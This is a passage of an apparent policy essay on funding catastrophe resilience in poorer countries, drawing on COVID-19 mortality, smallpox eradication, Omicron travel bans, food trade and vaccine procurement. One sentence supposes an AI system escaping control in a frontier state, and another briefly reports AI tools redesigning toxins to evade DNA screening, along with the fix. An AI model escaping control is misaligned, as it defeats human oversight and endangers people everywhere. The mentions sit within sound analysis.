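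One partial correction is to compare excess deaths with the number normally expected, which is lower in a young population. Msemburi and colleagues point out that Germany and Iran have about the same number of people, but Germany had almost two and a half times as many deaths in 2019, so 100,000 excess deaths would be a much larger percentage increase in Iran. Deaths in 2020 and 2021 were 22 per cent above normal in both the WHO's Americas and South-East Asia regions, 17 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Africa. In Peru, an upper-middle-income country, deaths almost doubled.

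Africa's low figure might be real, but nobody can be sure, because only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region had monthly national death records for the pandemic. For countries without records, Msemburi and colleagues predicted deaths from factors such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that came back positive, temperature and the strictness of lockdowns. They used countries with records to estimate how these factors relate to excess deaths, but those countries are not a random sample. In African countries with records, the ratio of excess to reported deaths varied widely, from about 1 in Tunisia to 12 in Egypt and more than 20 in Algeria.

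Pooling separate local studies does not solve the problem. *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries* combined results from eleven countries, but India accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the excess deaths, and the data for Kenya covered 300,000 people. The gap has outlasted the emergency. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, against 7 million reported COVID-19 deaths, and estimates that countries reported a cause for only about a third of the world's deaths in 2023.

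So COVID-19 supports the first premise for middle-income countries, especially in Latin America, eastern Europe and South Asia, but the evidence for low-income countries is inconclusive. The next pandemic also may not spare the young. The influenza of 1918, which was far deadlier than COVID-19, killed many young adults. A young population would have little protection against a virus like that, and the lack of oxygen and nurses would matter much more. In the invented example above, if the virus instead killed 1 per cent of infected people at every age, and worse care again doubled the risk, the poor country would lose twice as many people as the rich one.

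### Attacks aided by AI

Attacks that use AI have no death tolls to compare and no model as detailed as the one for famine. Writers have to reason from what makes a country vulnerable, and two features of many poorer countries have opposite effects on how vulnerable they are.

The first is weak institutions. If malware shuts down a power grid in a country with few electrical engineers and no security firms, the lights could stay off for weeks. If insurgents use technology companies' products to spread false stories about a new government, it might have no contacts at those companies, and much of the public may have come online only recently. Some writers also worry about slower damage. For example, hackers with AI tools might keep breaking into a region's new digital bank until people go back to cash. Few people may die, but the region would stay poor and so be easier to harm in the next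 disaster.

The second feature is low exposure. A cyberattack can directly disrupt only systems that rely on software. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that roughly a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries. Villagers who draw water with a hand pump and buy food with coins would not notice a cyberattack that emptied the shops in Rotterdam, at least for a while. In some regions, so few people may have the skills to misuse AI that local attacks are very unlikely, although any attack would do great harm. But this offers little protection, because attackers can be on another continent.

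Low internet use protects people from cyberattacks less than it seems to, because a clinic without a computer still gets its drugs through a port that uses them and its diesel from a company that takes payment by phone. The protection is also mainly limited to the poorest and most rural places. Kenyans make a large share of their payments by mobile phone and Indians use digital identity numbers to collect benefits, so both countries have a lot to lose from a successful attack. The protection will not last, either. Governments can buy digital systems much faster than they can train people to secure them, so a country that is digitising may become as exposed as a rich country before its defences improve. For cyberattacks, the argument from vulnerability is probably strongest for middle-income countries that are digitising quickly and weakest for the poorest places.

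None of this helps against a disease. If AI enabled someone to make a dangerous virus, people without internet access could catch it as easily as anyone else. COVID-19 is a better guide to that risk, with the caveat that it killed mostly older people and a designed virus might not spare the young.

### From many deaths to a priority

Even if a funder accepts the first premise for some hazard, the second premise, that resilience would avert a good share of the deaths, needs its own evidence. The National Academies expect the social consequences of a nuclear war to depend heavily on how resilient communities are. This expectation falls far short of showing that a particular programme would save a particular number of people, and the National Academies call for research to measure such effects.

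The good a grant does depends on the size of the burden and the share of it that the grant removes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people in country A and 100,000 in country B. A grant that averted one in every 10,000 deaths in A would save 100 people. If the same grant averted one in every 200 in B, it would save 500 people there, despite the smaller burden. But a grant could easily do more good in a poor country, because wages are lower there and the first oxygen supply in a district probably saves more people than an addition to a good one. Only comparing actual projects can show where a grant would do more good.

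The largest death tolls may be hard to reduce. In the famine model, the largest nuclear war would eliminate nearly all of China's food production. A three-month grain reserve would then mostly delay deaths by three months, unless it gave people time to develop new sources of food. After a smaller war, the same reserve might feed an importing country until trade resumed. Preparing for a catastrophe that kills fewer people might therefore save more lives.

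The best way to protect people in a poorer country may also be to spend money somewhere else. Jehn thinks the main obstacles to feeding people in a nuclear winter are trade, cooperation and inequality, since the physical means to produce enough food probably exist. In the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments banned exports to protect their own people and drove up prices for everyone else. If famine would reach Egypt or Senegal in the same way, an agreement that kept grain moving out of Australia and Argentina might save more Egyptians and Senegalese than any local project. Hardly anyone has worked out how such an agreement could survive a nuclear war, so this is more a reason for research than a plan.

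At most, the argument from vulnerability is a reason to look for projects in poorer countries. It supports spending some of the money there, since it would be surprising if no good project existed among more than six billion people. Showing that these countries should come first also requires a premise about what money can achieve.

### The appeal to equality

Some defenders of the argument will reply that this reasoning is unfair. They may say that if all lives count equally, people in Lesotho have the same claim to protection as people in Germany, but are currently far less protected.

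The third premise doesn't support that reply on its own. It means that a death in Lesotho is as bad as a death in Germany. A funder who believes this, and who wants to save as many lives as possible, will spend wherever a given sum averts the most deaths. In the example above that is country B, whether B is rich or poor. What the premise does rule out is a common bias: a foundation may not prefer to save 100 people in Germany when it could save 200 in Lesotho for the same money. (It also leaves aside the view that some lives matter more for the long-run future.)

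A different principle would support the argument better. Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose a funder gives a life saved in a poor country one and a half times the weight of a life saved in a rich one. A grant that saves 400 people in the poor country then counts for more than one that saves 500 in the rich country, by 600 to 500. But a grant that saves only 100 in the poor country counts for just 150. The principle can decide between grants that save similar numbers of people, but it would need a far larger weight to favour a project that hardly works. The principle would also favour Congo over Bulgaria, which is a problem for anyone who combines it with the COVID-19 figures, since those point most clearly to middle-income countries.

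A funder who counts years of life as well as lives has another reason to favour poorer countries in some disasters. People there are younger on average, so a catastrophe that kills at all ages takes more years from the average victim, although shorter life expectancy partly offsets this. The same funder would give less weight to COVID-19, because most of its victims lost fewer years.

### Responsibility

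The argument from responsibility begins with the fact that most poorer countries have no nuclear weapons and no company that trains the most advanced AI models, yet their people could die from either. A person who exposes others to a serious risk without their consent, to gain some benefit, normally owes them protection or compensation. If the same standard applies to states and companies, those that create these risks owe something to everyone else who bears them.

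Many governments have made a version of this case about nuclear weapons. Ross describes how countries without such weapons openly challenged nuclear deterrence from 2010 on, and how their campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. One of their main reasons was that a nuclear war could ruin the climate, and so the harvests, of countries that took no part in it.

The argument is strong where it applies, but poorer countries could also cause a catastrophe, and rich ones could be among its victims. India, Pakistan and China have nuclear weapons, and all three count as poorer countries. In the famine model, the war between India and Pakistan that produces 47 million tonnes of soot cuts the food available in the United States by 79 per cent if trade stops. Bangladesh and New Zealand would both be innocent bystanders in that war. The argument also doesn't cover every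 hazard. Nobody is to blame for a volcano, and it can be hard to blame anyone for a virus that jumps from a bat to a farmer. Rich countries may still have a duty to help in those cases, but it would rest on their wealth or on ordinary humanity.

The argument also leaves open what the responsible party should do. The owner of a factory that is leaking poison into a river should first stop the leak. Paying for water filters in the villages downstream comes second, and matters most if the leak can't be stopped or has already happened. By the same reasoning, a nuclear state's first duty might be to prevent harm at the source by reducing its arsenal, and an AI company's might be to do so by controlling its models more tightly. The argument supports resilience abroad to the extent that risk will remain whatever these states and companies do, and at present much of it does.

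A charitable foundation is in a different position, because it usually hasn't created the risk. (One whose money comes from an AI company may have to think harder about this.) It can agree that the United States owes Bangladesh a grain reserve and still conclude that its own ten million dollars would save more people elsewhere. It could also spend a little of that money pressing the American government to pay. If the government did pay, and didn't take the money from its existing aid to Bangladesh, Bangladesh would gain a reserve without any foundation having to choose it over other projects.

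## Whether weak defences in one country endanger the others

According to the arguments from vulnerability and responsibility, rich countries should help for other people's sake. A government that rejects both arguments may still have a selfish reason to pay, because some catastrophes that begin in badly defended countries will reach its own citizens. The strength of that reason depends on how the defences of different countries combine.

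### Three rules for adding up protection

A public good is something that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and X is the amount everyone gets, the three rules are:

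- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Farmers who each maintain a stretch of the same dike are only as safe as the lowest stretch.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If several laboratories look for a cure, the world needs only one to find it.
- Aggregate effort: X = x₁ + … + xₙ, or the mean, which keeps X on the same scale as the contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up in this way.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts goods that cross borders into the same three classes. Suppose three countries have protection levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where 1 is perfect. A donor can raise either the weakest country to 0.5 or one of the strong countries to 1.0.

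| | At first | Weak country raised to 0.5 | Strong country raised to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Best shot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The slogan that nobody is safe until everyone is safe is based on the weakest-link rule, under which the country with the weakest defences sets the level of protection for all. Under the best-shot rule, the country with the strongest defences sets that level, so helping the weak country does nothing for the others. If protection depends on the mean of all countries' defences, a given improvement is worth the same anywhere, so the money should go where improvement is cheapest.

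Many real cases fall between Hirshleifer's two rules, which Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. For example, if three countries have independent chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of getting through a decade without a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic, the chance that all three succeed is the product, about 0.16. Raising the weak country's chance to 0.5 increases this to about 0.41, while raising one strong country's chance to 1 increases it only to 0.18. The weak country matters most here, but the strong countries also affect the result.

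The rule also affects how willingly people contribute. With a weakest-link good, anyone who does less than the others lowers the result for everybody, including himself, so leaving the work to others gains him little, whereas with a best-shot good, each person can wait for someone else to act. Hirshleifer concluded that groups should fall further short of the ideal amount with best-shot goods than with weakest-link goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments where people contributed in turn. But a willing country may still lack the means to contribute.

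### Smallpox

Eradicating a disease is the clearest weakest-link good. A disease dies out in a country once the immune share of the population reaches a critical level:

p = 1 − 1/R₀

When nobody is immune, an average case of polio infects about 6 people (its R₀), so about 83 per cent of people must be immune to stop it spreading. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett's condition for eradicating a disease is that immunity reaches the threshold for that disease in every country where it circulates, including the one with the lowest immunity.

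Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1966, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign the next year, and within two years 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of the disease despite being poor. In September 1973 it was still endemic in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Health workers there relied less on mass vaccination and more on searching villages and markets for cases, isolating the sick and vaccinating everyone nearby. They stopped transmission in Ethiopia by the end of 1976, during a civil war, but refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, where the last endemic case occurred in October 1977.

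The intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $298 million, of which the countries with the disease paid $200 million and foreign donors $98 million. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, the American who led the campaign, as saying that most of these countries spent little more than they had already been spending on smallpox control. Rich countries gained a great deal from eradication. As long as the virus survived anywhere, the United States had to keep vaccinating its own people. In 1968 alone, this cost $92.8 million, nearly as much as all foreign donors gave during the whole campaign, and complications from the vaccine killed nine Americans. By one calculation, the United States saves as much every 26 days as it contributed in total.

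Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. Its first budget, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, passed by two votes. For seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, although they also gave vaccine. Barrett (2007) estimates in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the benefits were more than 400 times the costs (his earlier estimate was about 90 times). He notes that, in theory, donors had no reason to leave the funding to each other. They may have done so anyway, since money from any of them would have served equally well. Whatever the reason, the shortage shows that governments can fail to pay for a programme even when paying is strongly in their own interest.

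The last country with a disease can also have too little reason to eliminate it. Suppose elimination would cost that country $30 million and save it $20 million, while saving other countries $500 million. It won't act unaided, though everyone would gain if the others gave it $15 million. Barrett shows that other countries' success can make this worse, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and the last country faces less risk. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where the smallpox strain was mild and famine was a much bigger problem.

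Partial progress in one country helps the others less with eradication than it does under the simple minimum. In the example with three countries, raising the weakest from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubled everyone's protection. But if eradication requires a critical level of 0.8, a country that reaches only 0.5 will have fewer deaths, while the disease will survive and other countries will have to keep vaccinating. A donor who funds only part of the improvement needed may therefore get almost none of the benefit at home.

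Few diseases are as suitable for eradication as smallpox, which had no animal host and caused a distinctive rash. Influenza lives in birds and is easy to mistake for other illnesses, so a similar campaign could not eradicate it. Eradication also depends on institutions. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in *Resources* after the 2007 Bali climate conference, Barrett doubted that the world could eradicate smallpox if it had to start then, because Somalia's government had collapsed in 1991.

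### Early warning and the Omicron bans

Early detection of a new disease looks like a weakest-link good, but a weighted mean describes it better. An outbreak begins in one place, and the defences there get the first chance to catch it. The chance that the world catches the next one early is then

D = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

where q is the chance that the outbreak begins in a given country and d the chance that the country catches it. Take detection levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 again. If the weak country is the source of 60 per cent of outbreaks and the others of 20 per cent each, raising it to 0.5 lifts D from 0.48 to 0.66. If it is the source of only 10 per cent and the others share the rest equally, D rises from 0.83 to 0.86. A funder who cares about spillovers should therefore look for weak surveillance in the places where dangerous outbreaks are likely to start, which may not be the poorest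 places.

The formula leaves out the chance that another country might find the disease in a traveller. *Optimizing Global Genomic Surveillance for Early Detection of Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (2025) modelled how Omicron, the COVID-19 variant discovered in November 2021, spread among 29 regions. South Africa was the early source, but the United Arab Emirates and Europe soon added to the spread, and North America and Asia were major sources by the third and fourth weeks. Some small regions mattered a great deal because many passengers changed planes there. Good laboratories at such hubs could make up for weak ones elsewhere, so detection is partly a best-shot good. However, laboratories at hubs will usually find a disease later than a good laboratory at the source would.

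Omicron also shows why a government might prefer not to detect a new variant. Scientists identified Omicron in samples from Botswana and South Africa, and from a traveller who had arrived in Hong Kong from South Africa. On 26 November 2021 the WHO declared it a variant of concern. Britain was the first to stop flights from southern Africa, according to *Omicron*, an early review of the episode, and many countries followed. The restrictions cost South Africa an estimated $600 million in direct losses.

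England's travel ban seems to have achieved little. Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, used 115,622 virus genomes to estimate when each chain of infection in England began. Travellers had brought in six of the eight largest chains before the ban started. During the ban, the virus kept arriving from other countries with their own outbreaks. The roughly 6 per cent of virus arrivals that came before the ban ended on 15 December led to around 80 per cent of England's reported BA.1 infections up to the end of January. The study wasn't designed to estimate how many infections the ban prevented, so it cannot rule out that the ban slowed the spread somewhat.

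Studies of other countries reached similar conclusions. McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, call Canada's ban "largely ineffective" at reducing arrivals of Omicron. Of the transmission chains they traced for that variant, 72 per cent came from the United States and only 1 or 2 per cent from Africa. *Evaluation of risk-based travel policy for the COVID-19 epidemic in Scotland* found that most of Scotland's first Omicron cases were in people who had not travelled. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* found that restrictions did not delay the variant's arrival in Iraq.

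A government that expects such treatment has a reason not to report an outbreak. From 1951, international rules required countries to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. The WHO could not enforce this, and *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes how governments often broke the rule because they had seen how countries that reported were treated. About a quarter of states restricted trade or travel in response to swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report partly explains delays, though most policy treats the problem as one of capacity. Nobody has shown that the Omicron bans made a country hide an outbreak, but such concealment would be hard to detect.

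The same fear can make a government spend too little on laboratories, since it can't be blamed for failing to report what it never found. Even without bans, it would probably spend less than would be best for the world, because it pays the full cost of surveillance while other countries get much of the benefit. (*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) identifies the same problem in preparations for AI failures.) Some governments have also withheld virus samples because they doubted they would get a fair share of the resulting vaccines.

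So a donor that pays for a laboratory may not get early warning unless it also changes what happens to a country after it reports an outbreak. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* points out that reports can bring medical help and vaccines as well as restrictions. Rich countries could promise such help in advance and compensate the first country to report for its losses. In the Omicron case, $600 million would have been a lot for a foundation but very little for the governments that imposed the bans.

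### What a closed border can do

Rich countries would have less reason to care about health care elsewhere if they could keep diseases out. Some countries kept COVID-19 out for a long time. McLaughlin and colleagues cite research which found that New Zealand eliminated local transmission through closed borders and strict domestic rules until the Delta variant arrived in 2021. The country had vaccinated nearly all its adults by the time it reopened in 2022.

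Australia also gained from acting early. *Should international borders re-open?* (2021) estimates that 48,715 infected people would have entered the country during the study period if the borders had stayed open, and that the ban on travellers from Italy cut infections arriving from there by about 78 per cent. But in another model, which McLaughlin and colleagues cite, only the ban on travel from China delayed Australia's epidemic, and the later bans on Italy, Iran and South Korea were ineffective. The two results are compatible, because closing one route does little to delay an epidemic once the virus is arriving by several others.

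Partial border closures delay an epidemic only briefly because infections grow exponentially. Suppose infections double every three days, and a border policy stops 90 per cent of infected travellers. The epidemic starts from a tenth as many cases and needs about 3.3 doublings, or ten days, to catch up. Stopping 99 per cent delays it by about 20 days. *Are Travel Bans the Answer to Stopping the Spread of COVID-19 Variants?* (2021) found similarly short delays in a more detailed model of Europe, where even drastic bans by several countries together delayed the peak by a few weeks at best.

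A delay of a few weeks can be valuable if a country uses it to vaccinate people or prepare hospitals. Canada suspended flights from India in April 2021, when Delta was still rare outside India. Within four weeks, the number of new chains of infection arriving from India each week had fallen by a factor of 7.5. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that all of Canada's restrictions against variants together prevented at most about 560 deaths, and that the India ban accounted for most of the benefit. A government facing a much deadlier virus might close its borders more completely than almost any country did against COVID-19, and would then gain more.

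Closing a border in time depends on good surveillance abroad. The first Omicron infections probably reached England between 5 and 18 November 2021, before anyone had reported the variant. For a remote island that can close completely, borders may be an adequate defence against most pandemics if the warning comes soon enough. Germany has nine neighbours and constant lorry traffic across its borders, so it has a stronger reason to want outbreaks stopped where they start.

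### Asteroids and hijacked computers

An asteroid on course for Earth is the standard example of a threat that calls for a best shot. One successful mission protects everyone, so a country without a space programme does not endanger the rest. In the essay for Resources, Barrett is confident that someone would pay, because a single country would gain enough from its own survival to justify the whole cost. It is less certain that anyone would pay to deflect a smaller asteroid, since the country able to deflect it may not be the one it would hit. A mission that pushed an asteroid only part of the way could also move the point of impact from one country to another. The search for asteroids is partly an aggregate effort, because telescopes in the north can't see the far southern sky. A telescope in Chile may therefore be worth paying for, but its value doesn't depend on how well Chile could cope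 with an impact.

Criminals take over badly protected internet-connected devices in one country and use them against targets in another. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, to overload Dyn, an American company that helped browsers find websites. Many people couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. Many of the devices that Mirai infected were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

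The power of such an attack depends on the total number of hijacked devices, so protection resembles an aggregate effort, except that attackers rarely need every device they could take. If 10 million devices are open to them and they need 100,000, securing a million in one country will hardly hinder them. Banning the sale of cameras that all have the same password would be cheaper, and would work best in the countries where the manufacturers are based or sell the most. Potential victims can also pay for services that filter out hostile traffic.

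The weakest-link rule fits better where criminals can choose their base. A gang in a country whose police can't or won't arrest its members can attack hospitals anywhere, and if nine countries crack down, the gang can move to a tenth. Paying to train the tenth country's police helps if its government is willing but unable to act, but not if it tolerates the gang. Attackers with much better AI tools might need fewer hijacked machines and less help from a friendly government, so defences abroad would matter less to a rich country's safety.

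### Food

A food shortage spreads through trade, and the dangerous weakness may be in a country with plenty of food. Suppose ten exporters each sell 10 million tonnes of grain a year, and a drought leaves one of them with nothing to sell. Importers are short by 10 million tonnes. If three other exporters then ban sales to keep prices low at home, the shortage grows to 40 million tonnes, although the harvest has not shrunk further. Governments imposed such bans during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. Importers can also worsen the shortage by buying more than they need because they fear that prices will keep rising.

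A country's grain reserves can also protect people in other countries. An exporter with enough grain in store has less reason to ban exports, and an importer with a reserve doesn't have to rush to buy when supplies are short. Each country's production adds to the total food supply, but a surplus in one country helps another only if governments let it cross the border and someone can pay for it.

Argentina may be the best place to look for such a spillover. It is an upper-middle-income country with the largest food surplus per person in the world, and it lies far enough south to keep farming after many disasters that darken the sky. People who work on food resilience think it could feed up to 300 million people in such a catastrophe, more than six times its own population. By the mid-2020s, their advocacy there had drawn interest from some civil servants and technical experts, but no money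 from the government. The advocates hoped that research and field trials with official approval would give them access to government data and make the state more likely to eventually act on the results.

Specialists who advise on such campaigns tend to be optimistic. Of seven who answered a survey, six thought ten full-time advocates would have at least a 10 per cent chance of a policy breakthrough in the country the respondent knew best, and three put the chance above 50 per cent. But all seven had some interest in effective altruism, and a breakthrough could be as little as a new committee. They also said plans can easily go unused, and many doubted that international agreements would hold after a catastrophe, when governments would put domestic law first.

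That doubt matters a great deal in Argentina, which suspended beef exports for a month in 2021 just to hold down prices at home. A plan to expand harvests would do little for Egypt if Argentina banned exports in the first week. Outside funders might do better to pay for domestic food reserves and advance plans for how much Argentina would keep and how much it would sell. Even then, rich importers such as Japan could outbid poor ones, so help that Japan gave Argentina out of self-interest might not benefit Egypt.

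### Where self-interest is enough

A purely selfish government should pay for defences abroad if the harm they would prevent at home exceeds their cost and it can't get the same protection more cheaply. Eradicating a disease can easily meet both conditions. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* cites research on measles in which much of the global gain comes from sparing rich countries the cost of imported cases, while the gain to poorer countries acting alone is less clear. In such a case, it is in the rich countries' own interest to pay most of the cost of eradication.

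Detecting and containing new outbreaks probably passes the test too, at least in places where dangerous diseases are likely to emerge or many travellers pass through. If Nigeria had failed to contain Ebola in Lagos in 2014, other countries would have been in danger. Spending $100 million on surveillance would be justified if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic by just one in 10,000. However, nobody has measured that effect well, and a government would count only its own country's share of the losses. For rich countries that import a lot of food, food resilience in exporting countries also passes, provided that those countries would keep exporting.

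The selfish case for strengthening poorer countries' defences is weak for most cyber defence and fails for asteroids. It also fails for an AI system that escapes control in a frontier state, since a poorer country's defences would do little to stop the system from reaching anyone else. It doesn't justify much of what would save lives in poorer countries once a catastrophe was already global. Oxygen in a Congolese hospital would save Congolese patients but hardly change the number of deaths in France, so the French government would need a reason other than self-interest to pay for it.

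## Which defences can be copied, which bought and which only built

A defence has to be in place before the disaster, whoever pays for it. With AI there may be little time, because a capability that one company has this year may run on thousands of privately owned computers a few years later. Some writers expect most developing countries to lack the necessary institutions in 2030, but they consider three reasons for hope. Some defences may be easy to develop, so one or two simple measures could give a country much of the protection it needs. Others may be hard to develop but easy to copy, or easy to buy.

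The writers doubt all three. Airports everywhere adopted similar security measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the writers can't think of any measure that simple that would be enough against a catastrophic cyberattack or an engineered disease. They accept that code and written procedures are easy to copy. If one country invented a reliable watermark for AI-generated text, for example, others could use it straight away. But they think most adaptation needs complicated infrastructure. They expect poor countries could buy some protection, and mainly object that this would leave those countries dependent on foreign suppliers.

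These doubts arise because many countries lack the necessary foundations. A government needs a way to learn how people are using AI, and staff who know the weak points of its power stations, transport and hospitals (or the money to hire a firm that does). It needs clinics, clean water, routine vaccination and supply chains that keep working when many people are ill or in quarantine. Its officials need contacts at the large AI companies who will answer at short notice. For each kind of harm, some institution must have clear responsibility, good information, able staff and enough public trust that people will do as it asks. Few of these foundations are technical, and civil war or a shortage of engineers makes all of them harder to build.

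The list is a rough sketch. Many rich countries would fail parts of it, and not every defence needs every item.

### Copying

A software patch is among the easiest defences to copy. Once a company has written one, each further copy costs almost nothing, and a clinic in Malawi can download the same file as a bank in Zurich. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later attackers used that flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. In England the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts.

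A patch can protect a hospital only if the hospital has a connection that can carry the download, software that the manufacturer still supports, and somebody who knows which machines it owns and can restart them without endangering a patient. People who use pirated copies often switch updates off, and old equipment may not receive any. With automatic updates, the software company does much of this work for everyone, so changing a company's default settings may protect more clinics than running a training course in every country.

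Security standards are also cheap to copy, since a standard is only a document requiring, for instance, that a hospital keep offline backups and test them. However, somebody has to check that the standard is followed. A central bank can enforce one on commercial banks because it can take away their licences, and even poor countries usually have a central bank. But hardly any government would close its only cancer hospital for failing an audit. Even in Australia, most government bodies fell short of required cybersecurity practices. Airports had a much stronger reason to comply after 2001, because the United States can stop direct flights from an airport that fails its inspections.

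A country can gain protection against the misuse of synthetic DNA without copying anything, by importing its DNA from companies that screen orders. These companies make DNA to order for researchers, and under screening rules they are supposed to compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Free software can do the comparison. If Uganda's laboratories import all their DNA from companies that screen, an order from Kampala goes through the same check as an order from Boston. A country with its own DNA manufacturers also needs a law, an inspector, biologists who can recognise a false alarm, and police who know how to respond to a real one. The weakest-link rule applies to screening too, because an attacker can look for the least careful supplier.

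Fixes to the screening software also spread quickly. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software often missed them. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most of the redesigned proteins. Each company that installed the fix protected every country where it had customers.

Copied defences seem to reach poorer countries fastest when manufacturers build them into products those countries already use, so the writers are too pessimistic about defences of this kind. But most of the money would go to software companies and DNA manufacturers, many of which are in rich countries or China. A foundation could protect Malawi very cheaply this way without funding any projects there.

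### Buying

COVID-19 vaccines are the largest recent test of whether poor countries can buy what they did not develop. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, ran a scheme called COVAX with the WHO and others to buy doses jointly and share them out. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain's first dose. But the next deliveries came slowly, and after a year the vaccination gap between rich and poor countries was very large. The figures below, which exclude China, come from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*.

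| Income group | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 22 |
| Low | 4% | 3 |

Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to excess deaths in 185 countries and territories, and used it to estimate how readily the virus was spreading in each place at each date. They then ran the model again without vaccines, and estimated that vaccination had prevented about 19.8 million deaths in its first year. This assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, so the estimate is probably too high for countries that relaxed their rules because people were vaccinated.

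COVAX's goal for the end of 2021 was to vaccinate 20 per cent of the eligible population in the poorer countries it supported. The WHO set a target of 40 per cent for every country. In Watson and colleagues' model, 41 countries missed the COVAX target and 96 missed the WHO's. They estimate that if every country had reached the COVAX target, 156,900 more people would have lived, about half of them in 25 low-income countries. If every country had reached the WHO's target, they estimate that 599,300 more would have lived, including 200,000 in low-income countries and 347,500 in lower-middle-income ones.

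The range given for the COVAX target, 147,800 to 165,400, is narrow only because it leaves out the biggest uncertainty, how many people the virus killed. Using official deaths instead of excess deaths lowered the estimate of deaths averted by vaccines in low-income countries from about 180,000 to about 20,000.

Their results also suggest that who gets the first doses matters a great deal. By December 2021, about 24 million people in low-income countries had received a full course, and vaccination had averted roughly one death for every 130 of them. Reaching the COVAX target would have meant vaccinating about 60 million more people, and would have averted roughly one death for every 700 of them. In the model, health workers and the oldest people come first, so later doses go to people in less danger. Watson and colleagues did not model the same number of doses arriving sooner, which might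 have saved more people than a larger number arriving late.

Several things caused the shortfall. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, some manufacturers failed to deliver what they had promised COVAX, and other doses arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date. COVAX had also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute, and India stopped most exports in March 2021 as its own epidemic grew. In some countries many people didn't want the vaccine. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not ship its billionth until January 2022. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, an assessment of how efficient and fair the first vaccinations were, reports that the WHO's African region had received 625 million doses by the end of June 2022, two-thirds of them through COVAX. Those 625 million doses were 40 per cent of what the region needed to vaccinate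 70 per cent of its people.

The same assessment argues that COVAX could have prevented hoarding by investing more in vaccine development at the start. Early money would certainly have moved it up the queue. It's less clear that any contract would have kept India exporting during the worst weeks of its epidemic, since grain exporters also stop selling abroad when food is short.

Buying is least reliable when every country wants the same product at once. A government can avoid that competition by buying oxygen equipment, masks or backup generators in an ordinary year, though it can't stockpile a vaccine against a virus that doesn't yet exist. It also has to maintain the equipment for a disaster that may not come.

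African governments concluded that they should make vaccines themselves. In 2021 the African Union set a goal of producing 60 per cent of the continent's vaccines by 2040, up from about 1 per cent. Aspen, a South African company, obtained a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine under its own brand, but by the spring of 2022 it had received no orders, because the shortage had ended and buyers had other suppliers. In 2024 Gavi tried to address this problem with a fund of up to $1.2 billion over ten years, which pays African manufacturers when their vaccines win WHO approval and when they win orders. Several companies and institutes, including some in South Africa, Senegal and Egypt, have been building up production. But in 2026 Africa still imports nearly all its vaccines, and much of the new capacity is for putting imported vaccine into vials.

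Poorer countries elsewhere are far ahead in making vaccines. India's Serum Institute is the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by number of doses, and Indonesia and Brazil have long made vaccines for their own people. A factory in the region doesn't guarantee supply to its neighbours, as countries waiting for Indian doses found in 2021.

### Building: cyclones in Bangladesh

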